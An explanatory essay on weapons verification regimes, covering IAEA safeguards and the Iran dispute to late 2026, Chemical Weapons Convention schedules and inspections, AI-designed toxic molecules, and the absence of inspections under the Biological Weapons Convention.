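The inspectors' original complaint was that Iran's declarations were incomplete. They had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and had spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate on this since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning.

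The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report, which describes what happened next. The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November 2025, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran's programme.

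A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear facilities. Since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station. In June 2026 the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral is based on the June 2025 finding, which concerned the old uranium traces, rather than on the loss of access since the bombing.

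It was the first such report in twenty years. The board had previously referred Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. This time Russia and China, which can veto any new measure, had opposed the referral itself. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an analysis from an Iranian-American advocacy group, notes that the referral doesn't automatically trigger sanctions or military action but gives the Council a new basis for taking up the matter.

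In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this is a failure of control, not evidence of diversion. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 percent uranium remains at one site, which would be nearly five significant quantities. It can't say where the rest is or how much survived the bombing.

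It has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of low-enriched uranium, almost twenty times the weight of the 60 percent stock. But even if all of it were enriched to 3.67 percent, the ceiling in a 2015 agreement that no longer applies, it would amount to only about four significant quantities.

The Isfahan plant is a worse gap, because the agency's inspectors have never seen it and don't know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weiss also reports that satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels, though the images can't show what the vehicles carried.

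By November the agency had gone about 18 months without continuity of knowledge, against a detection goal of one month. Access alone would not quickly restore that knowledge, because inspectors would have to find and measure material that may be under rubble. If they found 50 kg less than expected, they would have to work out whether the bombs had scattered the missing material or somebody had removed it.

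### Two accounts of the deadlock

The United States, Britain, France and Germany hold Iran responsible. In a joint statement to the board in November, reported by Israel National News, they said that Iran had provided no information about its declared facilities or material, apart from Bushehr, and that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. They argued that the whole monitoring system would suffer if countries could choose which obligations to meet. They also cited repeated statements by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that there is no technical obstacle to inspectors returning.

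Iran blames the standoff on American and Israeli attacks, which Press TV's *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster, calls wars of aggression. In November Iran, Russia and China told the board that full inspections could resume only after the fighting and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attack. They cited the visits to Bushehr as proof that Iran was still willing to cooperate. Iran's mission in Vienna added that it had received no assurance that information given to inspectors would not help plan further strikes, and accused Grossi of failing to condemn the previous ones.

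Iran had failed to explain the uranium traces for years before the first bomb fell, so the war can't excuse that failure. The charge against Grossi is too strong. According to the text in Tabnak, he told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the agency's statute, although he stated this as a general principle.

The worry that declarations could help an attacker choose targets is much harder to dismiss. A safeguards declaration gives a facility's location, its layout and the amount of material inside, all of which an air force would want to know. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the agency's data, but even without proof, Iran could hesitate to draw up a new and accurate list of whatever survived. Safeguards depend on states believing that a declared site is at least as safe as a hidden one. Iran's declarations had given it little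 protection, and in September it asked the agency's General Conference to consider a ban on attacks against safeguarded facilities.

The November report suggests "incremental steps" that could create the conditions for inspectors to return, Hürriyet Daily News reports. These steps would not require either side to give up its argument. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there would be no access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands.

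### The 2026 review conference and the number of nuclear-armed states

The same dispute had already caused the NPT's review conference to fail in May 2026. According to Arms Control Today, Iran rejected the American language about its programme and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then decided not to put the text forward, so no country formally blocked it. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

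Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that the conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them. All three broke down over a regional dispute: a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, an occupied Ukrainian power station in 2022, and Iran in 2026. His approach might have produced a document in 2026, but one that avoided Iran would have contained little about the most serious safeguards problem of the day. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also finds continuing divisions over all three parts of the bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

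The treaty stays in force even if a conference fails, and its main result, keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small, has lasted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the five that the NPT recognises; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined; and North Korea.

The treaty is only partly responsible for this. Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection instead, and other governments gave up the idea because of the cost or under pressure from allies. Inspections probably made it easier to stick to those decisions, since a country that forgoes the bomb wants to know that its neighbours aren't building one. North Korea is still the only country to have joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb.

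## Chemical weapons: lists of substances and inspections of industry

A chemical weapon harms people through the toxicity of a substance. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on two materials that few plants handle, but companies use many ingredients of chemical weapons to make ink, pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) therefore had to give inspectors access to thousands of private factories, and governments needed the owners to cooperate.

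### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons and provided for no inspectors. Iraq was a party to the protocol when it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a chemical attack on Halabja in March 1988.

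Diplomats in Geneva were already negotiating a wider ban. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere, which the Soviet Union at first rejected but accepted in 1987. The attack on Halabja and the end of the Cold War sped up the talks. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the treaty came into force in April 1997.

Chemical trade associations advised the treaty's negotiators, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections. One reason was that Western companies had embarrassed the industry by selling Iraq ingredients and equipment for its chemical weapons. Managers also expected inspections and wanted to help write the rules, because an inspector with unlimited access could steal a valuable formula. Companies later had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries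 outside it. In 1997 the American trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

### Three lists under one ban

The general purpose criterion in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but a state that fills shells with it breaks the treaty. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. Ukraine and Britain accuse Russia of breaking that ban.

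No agency could inspect everyone who holds a toxic chemical, so the treaty lists some chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. The ban is not limited to these chemicals.

The *Annex on Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, and have either a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, and industry may make them in very large quantities. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment is versatile enough to make listed ones.

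The annual thresholds below come from the treaty's verification annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and from *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC).

| Category | Example | Sites must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
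| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, a solvent | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes in one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

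A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year for medical research does not have to declare it. This spares hospitals and universities a lot of paperwork, but 100 grams of a nerve agent is many lethal doses. The negotiators were mainly concerned with armies producing weapons by the tonne, and the thresholds suit that danger much better than the danger of a small group planning a single attack.

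The schedules also differ in which plants they cover. A plant must declare Schedule 2 chemicals if it produces, processes or consumes them, but Schedule 3 chemicals only if it produces them. A factory that buys thousands of tonnes of phosgene but makes none doesn't appear in its country's list of Schedule 3 plants.

### From a plant's declaration to an inspection

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of inks and dyes, and also of mustard gas. A factory that uses 15 tonnes of it a year to make ink is above the 1-tonne threshold, so it has to report to its government, which passes the information to the OPCW.

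The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* requires the government to declare each year's activities within 90 days of the end of the year, and to send a forecast at least 60 days before the next year starts. The declaration gives the factory's owner, its address, the building where the work takes place, and how much thiodiglycol the factory handled and for what purpose. The rule also covers any plant that passed the threshold in one of the previous three years, so pausing for a year wouldn't exempt the factory.

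Since 15 tonnes is also above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, the factory should receive its first visit within a year of its first declaration. The OPCW picks an unpredictable date and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. The inspectors have up to 96 hours on site. They compare the factory's records with the declaration and may follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery bay through the pipes to the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They also take samples to check for undeclared chemicals from the schedules, especially Schedule 1.

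If the records showed 16 tonnes delivered and 14 tonnes used in ink, the inspectors would want to see the other two tonnes. The treaty has no equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity", so they would have to judge for themselves how large a gap is suspicious.

During the first visit the inspectors also assess how risky the site is, based on how toxic its chemicals are, how much it stores and how easily someone could convert it to making weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return, up to two routine inspections a year.

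Inspections for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals are much lighter. They last at most 24 hours, and the government gets five days' notice. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* also caps the combined number that one country can receive in a year. The cap is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites in these two categories, or 20 if that is lower. Countries with more sites can therefore have a smaller share of them inspected. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 can receive only 20, so each site would be inspected once every 50 years on average.

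Funding also limits the total number of inspections. The revised OPCW budget for 2027 provides for 241 industry inspections worldwide. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, Britain welcomed this as a return to an earlier level.

### Managed access

The ink factory may have a secret process in the building next door. If inspectors ask to go in, the government can use managed access, a set of rules for answering their questions without revealing unrelated secrets. The rules are in *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, also on the American site.

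Staff may clear away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Inspectors who choose 5 buildings out of 20 have a one in four chance of picking the only one that contains a hidden laboratory. The government can also restrict the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, so that inspectors learn whether a sample contains sarin, for example, but nothing about the company's own product.

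In return, the government must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the inspectors' concern, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting them look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors may not remove a shroud themselves, even though the government is forbidden to use secrecy to hide a violation. If they aren't satisfied, they can only report how much access they got and how far it let them do their job.

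Managed access probably did more than any other rule to make inspections acceptable to companies and defence ministries. It works best when inspectors have a narrow question, such as whether a listed chemical is present. They would find it much harder to determine what a whole laboratory is for if half the equipment were covered.

### Why nobody demands a challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, so finding a secret one depends on challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at a site in another. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

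The inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The two sides may then argue for days about the boundary of the site, but the government has to provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Five days can pass between the warning and the inspectors' entry. While they wait outside, inspectors can log and photograph the traffic leaving the site and search vehicles under managed access, although people on foot and private cars are exempt. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples around the perimeter. Once access begins, they have 84 hours to inspect the site unless the government agrees to more.

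Five days might be enough to remove a small laboratory. Removing every trace of a production plant would be a lot harder.

No party appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that the accuser has to name the site and explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence in time. It might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. Governments usually have gentler options as well. They can ask another government to explain itself, or invite OPCW experts onto their own territory, as Britain did after a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

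Some officials and analysts have warned that the procedure will stop deterring cheating if nobody uses it. It can still deter without being used, because a government planning to cheat cannot be sure that others will never request an inspection. But the threat of inspection becomes less credible each time a government makes a serious accusation without requesting one.

### What the destruction of declared stockpiles left out

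The treaty has been far more successful at destroying weapons that governments admitted to having. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that this was the last of the stockpiles that parties had declared, and that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes since 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so together they accounted for almost all of the total.

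The work finished 16 years after the treaty's original deadline of 2007, largely because burning or neutralising old munitions safely proved slow and expensive. Even so, the nuclear treaties have achieved nothing comparable.

Inspectors confirmed that the weapons each country declared were gone, but could not confirm that each country had declared all its weapons. Many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks. In August 2026, three years after the announcement, inspectors verified the destruction of another 42 chemical munitions in Syria.

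Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they have declared nothing to the OPCW. The treaty also lets governments leave out weapons they buried on their own territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried, and weapons they dumped at sea before 1985. Recovering these weapons could be more dangerous than leaving them alone, but because of these exemptions, the declared total of 72,304 tonnes was never meant to cover all the world's chemical weapons.

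### How the schedules fall behind chemistry

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992, before the CWC opened for signature. But the schedules listed no Novichoks until after the Salisbury attack, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain attributes the attack to Russian agents, but Russia denies responsibility. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

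The treaty had always banned Novichoks as weapons under its general purpose criterion, and had always required states to declare any laboratory used mainly to develop chemical weapons, even if the chemicals were not in a schedule. But until 2020, the Schedule 1 declaration rules did not cover a laboratory that made Novichoks for a permitted purpose, such as testing protective equipment. Until then, inspectors who tested only for scheduled chemicals could also have missed Novichoks. The OPCW (2020) told parties that the usual Schedule 1 declaration rules would apply to the new entries.

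Slow procedure explains only part of the delay. Any party can object to a proposed change, and the decision then goes to the annual conference of all the parties. Governments had also deliberately kept quiet about Novichoks because adding a chemical to a public list shows other people what to make, and a faster procedure wouldn't remove that worry.

The schedules still have gaps. Britain also claimed in its November 2026 statement that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was "highly likely killed with epibatidine" in 2024. Epibatidine, a poison found in certain South American frogs, is not in any schedule.

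Software can now propose toxic molecules much faster than diplomats can list them. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They took a model that a small American company normally uses to find safe medicines and had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as potentially toxic enough to be weapons. Some were known nerve agents, and many others were new.

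The researchers did not make or test any of these molecules. The ratings were predictions, so some of the 40,000 may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make, and nobody knows how many would work as weapons. Anyone who wanted to use the list would still need ingredients, equipment and skill, and would have to avoid being poisoned while making the molecules.

Even if only a few would, adding chemicals to the schedules one at a time could not keep up. A schedule entry can cover a whole family of related chemicals, so some of the 40,000 may already be covered. The others would be illegal as weapons under the general purpose criterion, but routine inspectors would have no particular reason to look for them.

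### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW held its first global conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, with 190 participants from governments, industry and research. With British support, it has also run an AI research competition that selected four projects. During 2025, a temporary working group of 15 experts studied what AI means for the treaty. The OPCW published the group's findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

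The experts conclude that AI is already changing chemistry in ways that matter to the treaty. Some programs plan how to make a molecule and others predict how toxic it will be, and both could reduce the time and expertise a weapon maker needs. The experts are also concerned about automated laboratories, which can run experiments for remote customers. Advanced research centres are still the main users, but commercial versions are spreading. If a weapons project needs fewer skilled chemists and no laboratory of its own, the signs inspectors and intelligence agencies look for may change.

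Several of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. One is to build software that translates declarations, extracts the data and stores them in a searchable form, with a human expert approving each record. The group also suggests using AI to look for inconsistencies between declarations. This seems a sensible place to start, because an expert can catch the software's mistakes before they do harm. But the software would analyse only what governments chose to declare, so it would do little to help find a secret plant.

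To deal with misuse, the experts want a list of warning signs that national authorities could use, such as unusual patterns of questions to chemistry software or toxic chemicals being made without a legitimate reason. They also want the OPCW to track companies that offer such software, especially those that offer it to the public without checking users' identities, and to tell these companies about the risks.

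None of the 16 recommendations would require anyone to declare an AI model or an automated laboratory. A state that used a model to design a chemical weapon would break the treaty's ban on developing one. But the thresholds for declarations and routine inspections are set in grams, kilograms and tonnes of a chemical, and a model can produce a design without anyone making the chemical.

The experts also suggest that the OPCW itself use AI to study chemicals similar to known agents and look for ways of making those agents from uncontrolled ingredients. This could help the schedules catch up, because governments could consider new controls before an attack instead of after one. However, the OPCW would be compiling the kind of information that made governments reluctant to list Novichoks, and would have to keep it secret. The experts urge it to hire the data scientists and software engineers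 it would need for this work.

Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who became the OPCW's director-general in July 2026, according to TASS, will be largely responsible for acting on this advice, but the treaty's parties decide the inspection rules. At Dallafior's first annual conference, in November, Britain called for "substantial reform" of verification at the treaty's next review conference, in 2028.

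## Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has fifteen short articles, and none of them creates an inspectorate. It also has no thresholds and no schedules of agents like those for chemicals. Member states promise not to develop or keep biological weapons, and the other members can either trust that promise or try to check it themselves.

### Why the negotiators did without inspectors

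President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in November 1969 and toxins three months later, so signing the treaty required the United States to give up nothing more and might bind other countries. The weapons' low military value also made a treaty without inspections easier to accept, because a country that cheated seemed to have little to gain.

Inspections would have been very hard to get in any case. The Soviet Union generally refused to let foreign arms inspectors onto its territory, and nobody had worked out what inspectors would look for in a laboratory. A British draft treaty of 1969 did provide for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971 left this out, and the final treaty sends complaints to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

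Only one government has made such a complaint. In 2022 Russia claimed, without credible evidence, that the United States was running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten Security Council members abstained. A well-founded complaint against Russia would also fail, because Russia could veto an investigation.

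If a government decided that the weapons were worth having after all, the others had no means under the treaty of finding out.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 and soon expanded its weapons work. Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

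In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect it. In 1992 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that infected meat couldn't explain.

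The map required little more than weather records and information about where the victims had been. Investigators with prompt access could probably have drawn it within weeks instead of 13 years later. This is a good argument for a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks, even if routine laboratory inspections achieve much less.

Western governments learned how large the programme was only through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the network's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's account led the American and British governments to press Mikhail Gorbachev for access, and a joint team toured four sites in January 1991. Alibek, then still on the Soviet side, later described how staff had cleaned up and rehearsed cover stories. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons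 programme, but they couldn't prove it.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but disputes over access ended the visits within a few years. Western teams never entered Russia's main military laboratories. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

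### What an inspector would have to find out

Nuclear inspectors add up the material that entered a plant, subtract what left and check that the rest is still there. This works because plutonium, unlike microbes, doesn't multiply. A culture that doubles every hour grows almost 17-million-fold in a day, so the loss of a tiny sample could matter as much as the loss of a full tank, and no measurement of the tank would reveal it. Biological agents have no counterpart to the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. An empty store proves little, because a state could destroy its stock before a visit and grow another afterwards.

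The equipment is no easier to judge. A tank that grows microbes for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon, and a company may switch it between products several times a year for ordinary commercial reasons. Many legitimate factories have spare capacity, so an inspector who finds it can't conclude from that alone that a factory is making weapons.

Research is even harder to inspect, because the treaty allows protective work, which can require the disease agent itself. An inspector would have to judge the purpose of the whole programme from clues such as its secrecy and whether it matched a real public health need.

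Cleaning removes much of the remaining evidence. Laboratory staff sterilise their equipment every day, so doing so doesn't arouse suspicion the way scrubbing a uranium enrichment hall would. Uranium particles can also stay in a building for years. Genetic traces sometimes survive sterilisation, but a vaccine institute could have had a legitimate reason to handle the organism they came from.

These difficulties produce false alarms as well as missed violations. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 sites have suitable equipment and ten of them hide weapons work. If inspectors flag nine of those ten and 5 percent of the innocent sites, they will flag about 500 innocent sites. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged sites would be hiding weapons work.

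*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason. But UN inspectors did once uncover a biological programme behind a civilian front. After the 1991 Gulf War, they compared Iraq's imports of supplies for growing microbes with what its hospitals could have used, and found an unexplained surplus of many tonnes. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995. The inspectors had four years, sweeping powers from the Security Council and a defeated country to work in, and no treaty is likely to give them as much, but the large programme had still left traces in ordinary trade records.

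### The experts' study and the protocol of 2001

The parties took up verification again in 1991, when a review conference asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically feasible. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images and surveys of scientific publications to sampling and continuous monitoring on site. It found that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. In 1994 a special conference set up another group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

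The negotiations lasted until 2001. The chair's final draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, asked about doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said that no amendment could fix it. American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch violators, because a country making weapons would leave the site out of its declaration and a visit to any other site would reveal little. They also feared that inspectors would learn the weak points of American biodefence and the trade secrets of drug companies. They thought the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted it to restrict.

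The protocol's defenders replied that nobody had promised to detect every violation. They argued that declarations would give other governments something specific to question, and that the possibility of a visit would make it riskier to hide weapons work in a declared institute that had the staff and equipment for it. Drug companies already admitted safety regulators, and chemical companies had operated under managed access since 1997. The defenders also said that national governments would still make export licensing decisions. Some complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the provisions for visits and then rejected the protocol as too weak.

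The United States was partly right that the protocol would not catch cheats, since random visits to declared sites would probably not have exposed a programme as well hidden as Biopreparat. But the protocol also included investigations, and the Sverdlovsk case suggests that these could have worked. The United States offered no alternative system of inspections.

The worry about biodefence secrets became more awkward in September 2001, when The New York Times revealed several secret American projects, including a small test plant that officials had built to learn whether such a plant could be detected. Government lawyers considered the work defensive, but a foreign inspector might well have disagreed, and the United States had left the projects out of its voluntary declarations. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference adjourned for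 a year.

### The Working Group's unfinished text

Formal work on verification resumed only after December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group open to all parties. The group has seven topics, including verification, and can adopt a report only by consensus. The conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair's text from that autumn, proposes another group, solely for compliance and verification. It would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, investigations of suspected breaches, and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. The draft would also increase the treaty's support staff from four people to seven. Even if states accepted the whole draft, there would be about five more years of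 talks, with no inspectors in the meantime.

The parties agree that this follow-on group should exist but disagree about what it should examine. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States proposed limiting it to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Some other countries also wanted it to cover Article X, in which parties promise to share biological science for peaceful purposes. In their view, a rich country that refuses to export laboratory equipment may also be breaking the treaty.

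CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the August round day by day. American delegates again raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, which resembled its complaint about its nuclear sites. Delegates spent most of the week in small groups, and the verification group reached a compromise by borrowing wording from Article I. By the end, delegates had formally agreed on almost all of the disputed verification points.

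When the session closed on 21 August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the report, formally or informally, according to the chair's count in a United Nations transcript. He said the last steps were the problem. All of this agreement is provisional, and if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted. The remaining disputes included economic sanctions, the role of consensus in the new bodies, and the powers of the parties' annual meetings.

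Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that he was optimistic but that without a deal "we will go back to square one" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Individual delegates had also begun to talk quietly about moving the work to a different forum. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests using the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Since that treaty bans the use of biological weapons, its parties could build a system for investigating alleged attacks without settling the argument about Article X. But such a system would do little about secret stockpiles.

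The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the Working Group's tenth and last session for 7–11 December 2026. As of 4 December, the group had no final report.

### The American proposal for AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This came as a surprise, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea brilliant, according to Fluegel.

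The United States gave few details. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and Washington submitted no working paper to the talks that December. American officials instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again in the final paragraph of his remarks but didn't connect it to AI.

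Some of these uses are sensible. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime that they haven't agreed to. A program that looks for contradictions between declarations depends on members submitting them, which is voluntary under the BWC. Like a human inspector, it would also have trouble telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, because data about the two can look much the same.

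Fluegel accepts most of the technical objections but thinks diplomats should use the speech to win American support for the treaty as a whole, for instance by inviting the United States to supply AI tools to poorer members. Those tools could improve the declarations. The questions the United States asked in August 2026 about legally binding measures are better evidence of its position on verification than the speech is.

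### Controls outside the treaty

Instead of inspections, members exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks. The reports began in 1987. CBW Events (2025) gives a total of 117 for 2025 by that December, a record for the sixth year in a row. That is about 62 percent of the 189 parties. Nobody checks whether the reports are true, and the Soviet Union submitted them while Biopreparat was still working on weapons.

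Governments also regulate laboratories in their own countries. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps certain dangerous agents must register, keep the agents secure and let the authorities vet its staff. Congress tightened these rules after somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's biodefence laboratory. Locks, records and staff checks might help against such a person, but a treaty between states can do little. The standard of these rules varies widely between countries.

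Another control applies to companies that make DNA to order. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A group of companies adopted a common screening procedure in 2009, and several governments have published guidance since. Screening orders is useful because a few companies serve a very large number of laboratories. But in most countries the law doesn't require it, so companies that screen carefully have higher costs than competitors that don't.

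Screening by comparison also works best for sequences that resemble known dangers. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for screening that adapts as design tools improve. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening and laboratory regulation as parts of prevention, alongside separate work on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

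Member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. The agreement is a health treaty, but it is relevant to biological weapons because a country needs much the same laboratories, vaccines and warning systems whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

The agreement still lacks an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits. Under it, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data from a new disease in return for a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains that governments can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

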